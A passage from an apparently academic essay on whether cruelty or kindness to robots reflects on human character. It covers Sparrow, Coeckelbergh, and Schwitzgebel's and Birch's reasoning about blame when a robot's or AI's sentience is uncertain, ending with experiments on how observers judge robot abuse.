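In the remaining case, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks there would be something wrong with this even if you never found out. Many readers will accept this more easily than his verdict on the robot dog, perhaps because the act is aimed at a real person. In Sparrow's version for general readers, the ex laughs while beating the robot with a baseball bat. We might think much the same of an ex who laughed while slashing your photograph. The man who beats the robot dog at home has no particular dog in mind, as far as we know, so we have to look more closely at what he gets out of the beating.

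### One kick by four people

Because Sparrow's argument depends on what the person feels and enjoys, the same kick can show different things about different people. For example, four people might each kick a robot dog once, equally hard, and hear it whimper. One useful test is what each would do if the dog made no sound.

| Who kicks the dog | Why | If the dog made no sound | What the kick suggests |
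| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer | To check its balance | She would kick it anyway | Nothing bad |
| A young child | To find out what it does | He might try something else | Curiosity, though an adult should watch what he does next |
| An angry owner | It has knocked over a lamp | He would kick it anyway | A bad temper |
| Someone who enjoys the whimper | To hear it | She wouldn't bother | Cruelty |

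Only the last person fits Sparrow's account of cruelty. The angry owner also has a fault, but he might have kicked a printer in the same mood, and nobody would call that cruel to the printer. Sparrow says we may have reason to control our tempers even with machines, because of what our treatment of robots reveals about us. The owner's behavior is worse if he shouts at the dog and kicks it again until it sounds sorry, because then he wants more than to vent his anger.

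The child is the hardest to tell apart from the person who enjoys the whimper, since he may kick the robot dog again just to hear another one. If he is only curious, he will probably lose interest once he knows what happens, or he may feel sorry and pat the dog. If he comes back every afternoon with friends to make it whimper, his parents have reason to worry.

The test also avoids the carry-over argument's odd conclusion about the engineer who kicks robots all day. On Sparrow's view, she can kick the robot dog repeatedly without showing any cruelty, as long as she doesn't start to look forward to hearing it whimper.

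### Whether the man is only pretending

The man might say that he isn't cruel, because he knows that nobody gets hurt and he is playing at beating a dog as other people play at shooting soldiers. Some critics defend such play by appealing to a "magic circle", inside which it is a mistake to treat fantasy as reality. Sparrow has some sympathy with them, because art and literature would be risky if every thought a novel prompted counted as a commitment to a real belief or action.

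He replies that we don't always accept this defence. We typically condemn racist representations, for instance, and he sees no good reason to limit our criticism to those. This seems right, but it shows only that some fantasies are open to criticism, and the man wants to know why his is one of them.

The man is pretending less than he claims. An actor who plays a murderer pretends to be furious as well as to kill, but the man's rage and pleasure are real. A gamer's excitement is also real, so we have to ask what each of them enjoys. Many people would still play shooting games if the enemies were coloured blocks, because they like winning or playing with friends. Readers of detective stories mostly want to see the murderer caught. The man has no score to beat or plot to follow, and without the robot dog's cries he would have little left to enjoy. By the same standard, a player who abandons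 the mission to torture a prisoner looks worse than his teammates.

The man might say that he doesn't think of a dog at all when he hits the machine. Sparrow answers a similar defence of sex robots by arguing that what an act represents depends on how the community understands it, and that one person can't change this by having unusual thoughts. This is a plausible account of what the beating expresses to other people, but weaker evidence about the man's character. If he really didn't connect the cries with dogs, other people's understanding of them would tell us little about what he enjoys. Sparrow's other reply is better because it is based on the man's own choice of a robot that cries like a dog.

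The objection is harder to answer if the man enjoys the cries only because he is certain that no dog is suffering, and would be horrified to learn otherwise. Stephen Kershnar, whom Sparrow cites as an opponent, argues that enjoying fantasies of immoral acts needn't reflect poorly on our character. A defender of the man could add that cruelty is an attitude to real suffering, and that his attitude to real suffering is fine. Sparrow could answer that delight in the look and sound of agony is already a defect, which a kind person would be glad to lose. I think this is right, but the man's horror still counts in his favour. He is less cruel than someone who would carry on if the dog turned out to feel pain, although we can't tell the two apart by watching them beat the robot.

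Showing a vice is also different from doing something wrong. If beating the robot only reveals the man's cruelty, as a blood test reveals a disease, then he was just as cruel before he bought it, and it isn't clear why he should stop. Sparrow says that cruelty to a robot both expresses a cruel disposition and is evidence of one. He needs the first claim to criticise the act itself. Someone who writes hateful letters to his sister and never posts them has produced evidence that he hates her, but writing them is also one of the ways he hates her. If beating the robot is likewise one of the ways the man is cruel, he has a reason to stop even if nobody will ever find out.

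### Moral consideration without rights

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, also start from virtue ethics, but they conclude that social robots deserve moral consideration. Dolores is an android in the television series *Westworld*, set in a theme park where human visitors often mistreat the androids, sometimes sadistically, as The Veterinarian describes. They argue that mistreating a robot is "bad for the human user", because it reveals and strengthens a defect in the user's character and sets a bad example to others. They don't claim that it is bad for the robot. They also don't think that robots have rights, because today's robots aren't sentient and people make them to use as tools.

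This leaves them to explain why, if what matters is the user's character, he should be considerate to robots but not to cars or computer simulations, a problem Mark Coeckelbergh had raised in 2010. They answer with social recognition theory, which holds that people form their view of themselves partly through being acknowledged by others, for example as a parent or an employee. A car doesn't acknowledge its driver, but a robot dog can run to the door when its owner comes home and look up when he speaks. It seems to recognise him, and he responds to it as he would to a companion, even though he knows it is a machine.

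They describe how this could corrupt him:

1. The robot treats its owner as a master, although he has done nothing to earn authority and doesn't have to answer to anyone for how he uses it.
2. It obeys him and never judges or questions him, however badly he behaves.
3. He enjoys this and gets used to it.
4. He comes to feel entitled to the same devotion without owing anything in return.

They suspect that robot servants might corrupt an owner even more than human slaves would, because human slaves should at least make their master feel questioned. (This compares only the effects on masters, and the main evil of slavery is what it does to slaves.) They admit that there is little evidence that this corruption happens, and any prediction about how the owner will treat people belongs with the carry-over argument. But a man who enjoys having something cower before him may already be a worse person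 for it, however he later treats people.

They also think manufacturers put owners in a contradictory position by encouraging them to love the robot as a companion while selling it as a disposable tool. Making robots less lifelike would reduce the contradiction but could defeat the purpose of a companion robot. Encouraging owners to care more could leave them too attached to use the robot as intended or get rid of it.

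Cappuccio and colleagues excuse a worker who dismantles old robots or tests prototypes by kicking them, since he has no social relationship with the robots and his job requires him not to form one. Most people would want this verdict, but it fits awkwardly with the authors' claim that habits form largely below the level of conscious belief. If they do, it is unclear why the worker's job description should protect him from forming bad ones. The man who mistreats his robot dog at home might also claim the exemption, because he never formed a social relationship with it. Cappuccio and colleagues could reply that he bought the dog for its lifelike responses, whereas the worker would do his job just as well if the robots gave none.

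#### Consideration for the robot or a judgement of the user

Cappuccio and colleagues call robots moral patients, but they use the term loosely. They count a robot as a moral patient if actions that affect or target it are ethically significant. By this standard a grave would be a moral patient, because it matters whether someone spits on it. That doesn't show that the grave has interests, or that anyone could wrong it.

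If a man beats his robot dog in the last hour of his life, the beating has no time to become a habit, and if nobody sees it, nobody will follow his example. Cappuccio and colleagues could still say that it reveals a defect in him, but they could not also object for the dog's sake. If the dog were real, its pain would matter as much in that hour as at any other time.

They might answer that the relationship is what matters morally, rather than either party alone, but they describe the human as the only truly sentient element in it, so it can go well or badly only for him. Their "moral consideration" therefore consists of judging and advising the user. The advice can still be good. In their example of a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog, the parents should be careful about how they take it away, and might even hold a funeral. This would be for the sake of the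 child, who loses something she loves and may learn from it how to cope with sadness.

### Virtue as habit and practice

Coeckelbergh thinks that such accounts should pay more attention to where a person's habits come from. He borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a shared activity with its own standards of excellence, which people learn from one another. A nurse, for example, becomes caring by working with other nurses and patients, and she inherits standards that earlier nurses developed. If virtue grows in this way, vice probably does too. A child who kicks a robot may have learned to kick things at home, at school or at the football club, in which case the fault isn't only his.

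Coeckelbergh takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea that the body learns habits too, often without anyone intending it. People pick up ways of standing, moving and handling things from those around them. The child may have learned by repetition to kick things that annoy him, without ever deciding that this is acceptable. Coeckelbergh concludes that when someone abuses a robot, both he and his surroundings have failed. Those surroundings can also help him change, so we shouldn't assume that he will stay vicious.

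This applies better to the child than to the man at home, who beats his robot dog alone and bought it for that purpose. Coeckelbergh denies that any vice is truly private, and we could usefully ask who taught the man to enjoy this and who sold him the dog. But knowing how he came to hit things doesn't settle whether hitting this one is cruel. Boxers also learn to hit from other people, in a practice with standards of excellence, and we need an account like Sparrow's to explain how the man differs from them.

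Coeckelbergh's approach makes it easier to see how someone could learn kindness by treating a robot well. If a child can pick up a bad habit by kicking a robot, perhaps she can also pick up a good one by stroking it.

### Why Sparrow won't praise kindness to robots

Sparrow imagines a woman who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks, gives it treats and speaks to it in a kind voice. He has no inclination to praise her. He thinks that people can show real vices in how they treat robots but not real virtues, and he calls this an asymmetry. In his view, being "kind" to a robot isn't itself kindness, though he doesn't deny that she might *become* kinder through practice.

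The Frailest Thing's blog post *On the Moral Implications of Willful Acts of Virtual Harm* (2015) includes the example of a Minecraft player who takes a virtual dog on many adventures, feeds it, tires of it and chops it up. If he says he felt no attachment to it, most of us would apparently think he should have. On this view, good people form some attachments even to virtual objects. But even if it is a bad sign to feel nothing for the dog, it may not be admirable to feel something. We might be alarmed by someone who never laughs, but we don't admire everyone who does.

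Sparrow had not run an experiment to find out how many people share his intuitions, though his audiences at conferences and seminars suggested that quite a few do. In any case, he thinks we *ought* to judge kindness and cruelty differently, and he gives two arguments for this.

#### Failed attempts

Following Aristotle, Sparrow says that there are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, just as there are more ways to be sick than healthy. Apparent virtue is more likely to be false than apparent vice is. Overlooking cruelty is also worse than overlooking kindness, because a kind person who misses some praise will probably stay kind, while a person whose cruelty goes unnoticed may go on being cruel. So we have reason to be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice.

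We think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, but we don't think trying to help is nearly as good as helping. The gap is wider when the attempt could never have worked. Someone who tries to poison his uncle with what turns out to be sugar is still a would-be murderer, but someone who responds to a famine by sending a box of cookbooks gets little credit, and we may begin to doubt that he cared very much. A robot can't be hurt or helped. Sparrow thinks this hardly makes cruelty to it less cruel, but makes kindness to it much less like kindness.

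Sparrow admits that the comparison doesn't fully support his argument, because being kind to a robot is still some evidence of a kind disposition. The comparison also doesn't quite fit the man at home. The poisoner believes he is killing his uncle, but the man knows he isn't hurting a dog, so he hasn't tried and failed to hurt one. The comparison would suit an owner who thinks his robot can feel. To show that the man at home is cruel, Sparrow has to rely on what the man enjoys.

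#### Practical wisdom

Sparrow's other argument is that every virtue needs practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what a good life is, what to aim at in a given situation, and how the world works. Kindness aims at the welfare of people and perhaps other sentient creatures. A person with practical wisdom would know that a robot has no welfare to improve, so being nice to one isn't kindness. Vices don't need practical wisdom, since a cruel person can be badly wrong about the world and still be cruel, although he may be less successful at it.

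Sparrow does accept some reactions to robots as evidence of kindness. Someone who winces when a man kicks a robot dog, for example, may be reacting out of concern for real dogs. Sparrow is more doubtful about people who seek out such feelings, because he thinks that someone who seeks out and enjoys stories of virtue risks mistaking them for real virtue. He also finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs. So the participants in Kate Darling's workshops who couldn't bring themselves to smash a toy dinosaur might have shown some kindness. The guilt that Lila's owner felt about her robot dog is a less clear case, because it was spontaneous but seems to have been about Lila rather than real dogs.

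Sparrow makes an exception for reasonable mistakes. If you carry a shivering dog in from the snow and only then discover that it is a robot, you may have shown real kindness, provided anyone would have made the same mistake. He says "may" because some philosophers would judge practical wisdom by the facts rather than by what you could have known. He thinks the exception will rarely apply, since no robot yet made could reasonably fool anyone for more than a moment in ordinary circumstances.

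### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes the asymmetry at almost every point. He first argues that even if people condemn vice faster than they praise virtue, perhaps they shouldn't, since they could encourage kindness, including kindness to robots, by praising it more. This is a fair answer to anyone who appeals only to what people happen to think. But Sparrow also argues that we should be suspicious of apparent virtue because it is often fake and overlooking a vice is harmful, and Coeckelbergh doesn't really answer that argument.

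Sparrow then argues that vice requires knowledge too. If a vice is a habit of deliberately doing wrong, a cruel person has to know how to do harm and why it is bad. Ignorance would therefore rule out cruelty just as it rules out kindness. This seems partly right, since a toddler who pulls a cat's tail isn't cruel if he has no idea that it hurts. But someone who sticks pins in a doll to give his rival a heart attack is malicious, even though he is wrong about what causes heart attacks. He knows what suffering is and wants to cause it, and malice seems to require no more knowledge than that. Kindness requires more, if Sparrow is right that it has to be directed at someone who could benefit.

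Coeckelbergh's best argument is that someone could practise gentleness on a robot in order to be gentle with people later, much as pilots train safely in simulators before they fly real aircraft. She has a sensible plan and knows that the robot is a machine, so she doesn't seem to lack practical wisdom. Sparrow can accept all of this, because he allows that a person might become kind by practising with a robot, just as a pilot can train in a simulator without actually flying anyone anywhere. Coeckelbergh doubts that we can separate practice from the real thing this way when the virtue is partly a matter of feeling. If a girl feels tenderly towards her robot dog every day and behaves accordingly, it is hard to say what is missing other than a dog that can feel.

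Coeckelbergh imagines a person who knows that a robot is a machine but thinks it is intelligent, when in fact somebody is operating it by remote control. He warns that if a single false belief were enough to spoil kindness, many people who are kind to animals wouldn't be virtuous either. Sparrow can easily answer that only some beliefs matter. A woman who thinks that her dog understands English can still be kind to it, because she is right that it can be happy or miserable. Coeckelbergh also considers someone who is kind to a robot because she believes that kindness leads to more kindness. She needn't have any illusions about the robot. But if she does it for the sake of people who will benefit later, she is being kind to those people rather than to the robot.

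Coeckelbergh also thinks that Sparrow is inconsistent about consequences. Sparrow condemns the man with the bat without considering what the beating leads to, but he seems to want kindness to have consequences for whoever receives it. Coeckelbergh thinks that consequences matter to virtue, and he doubts that we could call a totally isolated person virtuous if nothing she did had any effect. Sparrow's position is less inconsistent than this suggests, because he requires only that there is somebody to save, not that the attempt succeeds. He gives some credit to a person who tries to save a life and fails.

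Sparrow says that we can be kind to animals but not to robots, because robots feel nothing. Coeckelbergh objects that this still commits Sparrow to a claim about what the robot is, whereas people turned to virtue ethics so that they could judge the user without settling that question first. He suspects a bias in favour of humans and asks who gets to decide what a robot is. He points out that companies want their customers to see it as a friend, and that white men used to decide, wrongly, that women, people of other races and animals had fewer or different needs. He also questions whether there is any fact about what a robot is that is independent of how people talk about it.

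This last doubt has the same problem that the relational view had with slavery. If there were no such facts, we couldn't say those men were mistaken.

Coeckelbergh is nevertheless right that the asymmetry depends on a claim about the robot. If robot dogs could suffer, Sparrow could still condemn the man with the bat, who would then also have a victim. But Sparrow could no longer refuse to praise kindness to robot dogs, because there would be someone to be kind to. He thinks there is no serious doubt that today's robots can't suffer. But if it were unclear whether a future robot dog could feel, an owner who stopped her children from kicking it, in case it could, might be showing the practical wisdom that Sparrow says kindness requires.

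## Blame when the user is mistaken or unsure about what the robot feels

So far the man at home has mostly known that his robot dog feels nothing. But an owner could be unsure whether his dog suffers, or wrong about whether it does. His beliefs matter a great deal to whether he deserves blame, even though they don't change whether the dog is in pain.

### Wrong acts and blameless people

Philosophers distinguish between whether an act is wrong and whether the person who did it is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. His act is wrong because it hurts her for no good reason. But if he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, meaning something that blocks blame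 for a wrong act.

On the usual view, a person is blameworthy only if he had enough control over what he did and understood enough about it. He plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may result, and that he could do something else. The man with the bat has plenty of control and knows that he could go for a walk instead, so the question is whether he is aware of hurting anything.

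Being aware of something in this sense doesn't require good evidence. In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife's tea with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't *know* that it's arsenic, but it is, and she dies. His poor evidence does nothing to excuse him. Likewise, an owner who correctly believes that his dog feels pain, but only because a fortune teller told him so, can't defend hurting it by pointing out that fortune tellers are unreliable.

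### Four versions of the man at home

We can now vary what the dog feels and what the man believes separately.

| | The man believes that the dog can feel pain | The man believes that it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The dog can feel pain** | He wrongs the dog and is blameworthy for it. | He wrongs the dog. Whether he is blameworthy depends on how he came to believe that it can't feel. |
| **The dog can't feel pain** | He doesn't wrong the dog, but he is blameworthy for trying to hurt it. | He doesn't wrong the dog, and he isn't trying to hurt it. |

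In the bottom left, the man hears the cries, concludes that the dog is in agony, and beats it for that reason. The cries are actually a recording. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji, hold that blame depends on what a person takes himself to be doing, so he can be blameworthy even for an act that isn't wrong. Others think he must have true beliefs about what makes his act wrong. They can still blame this man for *trying* to torture a dog, because he is right that he is trying to. Sparrow's comparison with attempted murder fits this man exactly, though it didn't quite fit a man who knows that his dog is a machine.

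A man who mistreats his robot and would be disappointed to learn that it couldn't feel is worse than one who would be horrified to learn that it could.

He has the same belief as the man in the top left, but only the man in the top left has a real victim. If blame depends only on what each man thinks he is doing, they are equally blameworthy and differ only in luck. Many people would still be angrier with the man whose dog suffered. He has more to put right, because he has injured an animal, but it isn't obvious that this makes him a worse person.

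Either man might add that he sees nothing wrong in hurting a dog he paid for. Some philosophers think this excuses him, because a person must believe his act is wrong to be blameworthy for it. Others, such as Elizabeth Harman, think it is enough that he is aware of the features that make it wrong, including the pain.

The man in the top right may have as good an excuse as the nurse who injected a mislabelled drug. Suppose he has read an independent engineer's report on the dog, which explains that a pressure sensor triggers a recorded yelp. Nobody outside the company knows that the latest model also contains something that suffers. We can hardly blame him for hurting the dog. (If he enjoys the yelps, Sparrow's criticism of his character still applies.)

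Doctors have made a similar mistake about a human being. The philosopher Jonathan Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast about Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state and needed no pain relief. She was aware of what was happening, and wrote a harrowing account of it after she recovered. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, add that the doctors intubated her without sedation for months. Birch says that in 1994, when there was barely a science of consciousness, an expert taskforce declared with great confidence that such patients were not conscious.

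A doctor who follows expert opinion usually has a good excuse. But pain relief would have been easy to give, and the doctors only needed to think that Bainbridge might be conscious to see a reason for it.

### Careless and convenient disbelief

Now suppose the box contained a leaflet warning that the new model may be able to suffer, and the man threw the leaflet away unread. Holly Smith calls this kind of act a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what he does later is wrong. Most philosophers think ignorance is not a full excuse if the person is to blame for it, but they disagree about when he is to blame.

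Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when a person is culpable for their ignorance. According to volitionism, they are culpable only if they were aware that they ought to have informed themselves better. According to attributionism, they are culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern.

The argument for volitionism goes roughly like this:

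1. The man's ignorance excuses him unless he is to blame for it.
2. He is to blame for it only if it came from an earlier act for which he is to blame, such as throwing away the leaflet.
3. He is to blame for throwing away the leaflet only if he knew at the time that he shouldn't, or if he was to blame for not knowing.
4. If he didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier act, and ask the same question about that.

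We can stop only when we find a moment when he did something he consciously believed he shouldn't do. Such moments are probably rare, so volitionists conclude that many, perhaps most, of the people we blame for ignorant wrongdoing are blameless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think the argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

William FitzPatrick would reject the third step. He thinks ignorance is culpable if we could reasonably have expected the person to do better and he failed because of vices such as laziness, arrogance or self-indulgence, even if he doesn't recognise them as vices. Neil Levy objects that a man who sees no reason to read the leaflet can't rationally decide to read it, so we can't reasonably expect him to. Levy's view would give the safest excuse to whoever cares least about whether his dog can suffer, which seems wrong. FitzPatrick's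 account is more plausible here, though Levy is right that it is odd to expect a person to act on reasons he can't see.

A user who denies that a robot has feelings because it suits him is usually worse than one who is too lazy to find out, because he half suspects the truth. Haji discusses a woman who wants to fit in with friends who say that nobody has to pay taxes. She talks herself into agreeing, but underneath still believes that not paying is wrong. If she doesn't pay, she seems blameworthy, because she acts against that belief. A man who likes beating his robot dog might similarly talk himself into thinking that it is only a machine.

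We can sometimes tell that a user is believing what suits him by seeing whether his belief changes with his interests. If he tells his sister that the robot dog is just a toy when she asks him to stop mistreating it, and then advertises it for sale as a dog that "really feels things", his disbelief isn't much of an excuse.

A person can also be right about what a robot feels and still be careless. *Dangers on both sides*, an essay on the risks of misjudging AI sentience, criticizes people who responded to Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's LaMDA had feelings by dismissing even near-term AI sentience as too ludicrous to discuss. The essay accepts that Lemoine's evidence wasn't strong and that very likely no current AI system is sentient. Someone who reasons like these critics may be right about LaMDA, but would have said the same about a system that could feel.

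How much checking we can expect of an owner depends on the machine and on what he plans to do to it. For a cheap toy with a recorded yelp, a glance at the instructions would probably be enough. Carelessly concluding that a robot has feelings can also be dangerous. If an owner decided from one convincing whimper that his robot dog was a fellow creature, and then carried it out of a burning house before going back for his neighbour's child, we would want to know why he hadn't looked into it sooner.

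### When the man isn't sure

Many owners of a sophisticated robot dog would neither believe nor disbelieve that it can feel. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who admits that an act might be wrong can be blameworthy for doing it, even if they aren't to blame for being unsure. Guerrero appeals to a principle that we should hold back when we don't know whether we would do harm. Similarly, *Why digital minds could be a big deal* argues that we shouldn't kick an animal just for fun when we are unsure whether it is a moral patient.

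A person is reckless, in the ordinary sense, if he knowingly risks harming someone without a good enough reason. He is negligent if he fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. The man who threw away the leaflet was negligent. A man who reads it, thinks "maybe it does hurt", and hits the robot with the bat anyway is reckless. Whether a reason is good enough depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

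Suppose there is a 1% chance that the dog can feel, that a beating does it 500 units of harm if it can, and that the man's enjoyment counts as 1 unit of benefit. The expected harm is 0.01 × 500 = 5 units, five times the benefit. The expected harm and the benefit would be equal if the chance that the dog can feel were 0.2%.

The result changes if holding back would make people lose more. In every case in the following table, the blow would do 500 units of harm if the robot can feel.

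| Why someone hits the robot | Benefit to people | Chance of sentience at which expected harm equals the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For fun | 1 unit | 0.2% |
| To check that a care robot won't fall on a patient | 50 units | 10% |
| To clear the way to a child in a burning house | 100,000 units | None, since the benefit is greater even if the robot can certainly feel |

At a 1% chance of sentience, hitting the robot for fun would be reckless, but testing the care robot would be reasonable. If new evidence raised the chance to 20%, the expected harm of the test would be 100 units, and the engineer should look for another way to do it.

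The numbers are very rough. Some people would object to trading one being's pain against another's pleasure at all, and many would give no weight to pleasure in cruelty. Both objections strengthen the case against the man.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, gives a similar example with higher stakes. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an AI system is a person with the moral status of a human being, and its owner deletes it to save $10 a month for a Disney subscription. Schwitzgebel compares this to rolling a die for the same subscription, knowing that somebody nearby will die if it lands on 1. The roll probably won't kill anyone, but that is a terrible defence. He concludes that ignorance would be at most a partial excuse for mistreating such a system.

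So far this is ordinary expected-value reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a distinctively precautionary rule must sometimes require more. For example, it might require us to give up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of 500 units of harm, although the expected harm is only 5. Expected-value reasoning would permit a balance test with this risk if it were worth 8 units to people, but the precautionary rule would forbid it. If the chance is 1%, the man should put down the bat under either approach, so he doesn't have to decide between them.

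### Letting tiny probabilities decide

The chance that the simple robot dog in Sparrow's story feels pain is probably far lower than 1%. If it were one in a billion, the expected harm would be far too small to outweigh even a little fun. We could avoid this result by giving the man's pleasure no weight, but then any chance of pain would count decisively against him, and also against someone who punches his sofa for fun, because nobody can prove that a sofa has no chance of feeling pain.

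Multiplying small numbers by very large ones can lead to much stranger conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that an insect has at least a millionth of an average human's capacity for pleasure and pain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so if moral concern is proportional to this capacity, insects together would count for over a thousand times as much as humanity. The expected total would be the same if each insect instead had a one-in-a-million *chance* of a human-sized capacity. One of them is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise the principles that lead to that conclusion.

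One solution is to ignore chances below some threshold. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told 80,000 Hours that we should ask whether there is a "reasonable, non-negligible chance" that AI systems matter, rather than whether they definitely or probably do. If there is such a chance, he said, we should give them at least some moral consideration. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future, and that AI companies therefore already have responsibilities.

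Sebo's standard lets us ignore the chance that a sofa can suffer, but any precise threshold looks arbitrary. If we set it at 1 in 1,000, we would have to consider a chance of 1 in 900 but could ignore one of 1 in 1,100. A company could also sell a million robots that each fall just below the threshold. Because they share a design, probably either all of them can suffer or none can, and it seems wrong to ignore the risk of a million robots suffering because the risk is negligible for each owner.

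#### Birch's sentience candidates

Birch relies less on numbers. In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, he calls something a "sentience candidate" if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the candidate and design precautions. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses and crabs. Birch holds that it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate, and he would have panels of citizens help decide this.

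A sofa isn't a candidate for sentience, because we have no evidence that it might feel. The man's toy dog probably isn't one either. In *AI Consciousness*, Birch warns that millions of users will soon attribute humanlike consciousness to AI because it mimics humans and plays roles. He also thinks that AI might achieve genuine but profoundly alien forms of consciousness, which current theories can't confirm or rule out. If a whimper is what makes an owner unsure whether his robot suffers, he may therefore be unsure for a bad reason, since a machine that could suffer might never make a sound.

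Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that people can argue at length about what counts as "realistic" or "irresponsible". They also question Birch's reason for erring on the side of caution, which is that treating sentient beings as unfeeling tends to do much more harm than the opposite mistake. Suppose a runaway trolley will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour. We can't tell which choice is the cautious one without knowing how much ants can suffer, which is the point in dispute. This is a good objection when protecting one being means sacrificing another, but the man can leave his dog alone without anyone dying.

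They also object that Birch emphasises harm at the expense of liberty. John Stuart Mill thought that society needs good reason to believe that someone is doing harm before it restricts him. But this is about when other people may stop the man, and doesn't help him decide whether to stop himself.

Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) considers it premature to devote significant resources to the question while AI is causing other harms. Birhane and van Dijk make a similar complaint. These objections may be a reason not to fund a large research programme on robot pain, but they have little bearing on whether the man at home is to blame.

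### Schwitzgebel's dilemma

The hardest cases involve machines that might be persons and that we could protect only by giving up a great deal. Schwitzgebel says an AI system has debatable personhood if it is reasonable to think it might deserve the same moral consideration as a human being, and also reasonable to think it might deserve far less. If we refuse such systems full rights, we may enslave and kill huge numbers of persons, but if we grant those rights, we may sacrifice real people for things with no interests worth the sacrifice.

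He imagines a fire with six of these robots in one room and five humans in another, when we can save only one group. If the robots have equal rights, we should save the six robots and let the humans die.

We might try to compromise by weighting each robot by the chance that it is a person. If that chance is 15%, six robots would count for 0.9 of a human, so we would save five humans over six robots. But a hundred robots would count for 15 humans, so we would save the robots over the five humans. Schwitzgebel thinks this compromise is unsatisfactory because the robots get far less than they deserve if they are persons, and people may still die for machines if they aren't.

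In a later post, *Debatable AI Persons*, he compares this proposal with four others: no rights, full rights, animal-like rights and "patchy" rights. With animal-like rights, people would need a good reason to delete a system and couldn't abuse it for fun. Humans would give up very little, but if the systems were persons, they would still be slaves. With patchy rights, a system might have full protection against assault and robbery but no right to vote or reproduce. He thinks this might be the best arrangement if such systems exist, although any that were persons would still be second-class citizens.

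In *Humanlike*, a book draft dated July 2026, Schwitzgebel (2026) predicts that within five to thirty years we will create AI systems that may or may not deserve humanlike rights. He argues that we should minimise the creation of systems whose moral standing is open to radical disagreement. In his announcement of the draft, *New book in draft! Humanlike*, he writes that these systems might be as richly conscious as human beings or as blank as toasters, and that we won't have good grounds for deciding which.

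Schwitzgebel concedes that this policy might block some of the most advanced AI projects and that it would need an unlikely degree of cooperation between companies and governments. It might also prevent the creation of beings whose lives would have been well worth living.

The dilemma makes little difference to an owner who wants to beat such a robot for fun. Of the five arrangements in *Debatable AI Persons*, only the one with no rights would let him do it without penalty. He doesn't have to choose among the other four before deciding against the beating, though the rescuer at the fire might have to choose.

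## How observers judge people who mistreat or help robots

Sparrow's criticism of the man at home starts from an intuition that he expects many people to share. Psychologists can test whether they do by showing people a video or story in which someone harms or helps a robot and asking what they think. In some experiments, they ask about the robot, for example whether it can feel pain. In others, they ask whether the act is acceptable, or what the person who did it is like.

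### The same abuse with a robot and a human victim

In June 2019 the video studio Corridor Digital released a spoof in which engineers torment the humanoid robot Atlas until it turns on them. The studio had filmed people abusing an actor and then mapped a computer-animated Atlas onto his movements, so the same abuse existed in two versions. For *The morality of abusing a robot* (2020), Bartneck and Keijsers cut 14 clips of abuse from each version, ranging from insults to a shooting. Of their 127 online participants, 59 saw the human victim and 68 saw the robot.

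After each clip, participants rated the behaviour on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) to "required" (7). The average rating was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, so both fell between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". A gap this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.275).

Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. Their result doesn't establish this, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Their figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about a third of a point. They had also excluded 39 people who had seen the film before or found it unrealistic, and with everyone included the gap grew to 0.2 points (p = 0.076). The human version may also have looked staged, since 23 of the 34 people who called the clips unrealistic had watched the human victim. If some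 of the remaining participants also suspected that the actor wasn't really being hurt, they may have judged his abusers too leniently for a fair comparison.

Participants rated the act, so we have to guess whether they were thinking of the robot or of the people attacking it. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that participants either saw the robot as humanlike or thought that abusive behaviour is immoral whoever the victim is. They favour the first explanation because of two further clips, in which the victim fights back. Participants found this more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), so it evidently mattered to them whether the victim was a human or a robot. But the engineers are the ones getting hurt in those clips, and participants could have objected to a robot attacking people without having any view about people who attack robots.

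They also argue that participants who thought the robot felt nothing should have rated the abuse as less immoral. This follows only if abuse is wrong because of the victim's pain, which Sparrow denies.

### Whether harm makes a robot seem to have a mind

Some psychologists think we understand every moral act as involving two parties, one who acts and one who benefits or suffers. If an act looks cruel but has no obvious victim, we supply one by supposing that the target can suffer. In 2013 Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported this "harm-made mind" effect for robots, patients in a vegetative state and the dead. All three seemed more capable of feeling pain to people who had read about someone harming them on purpose.

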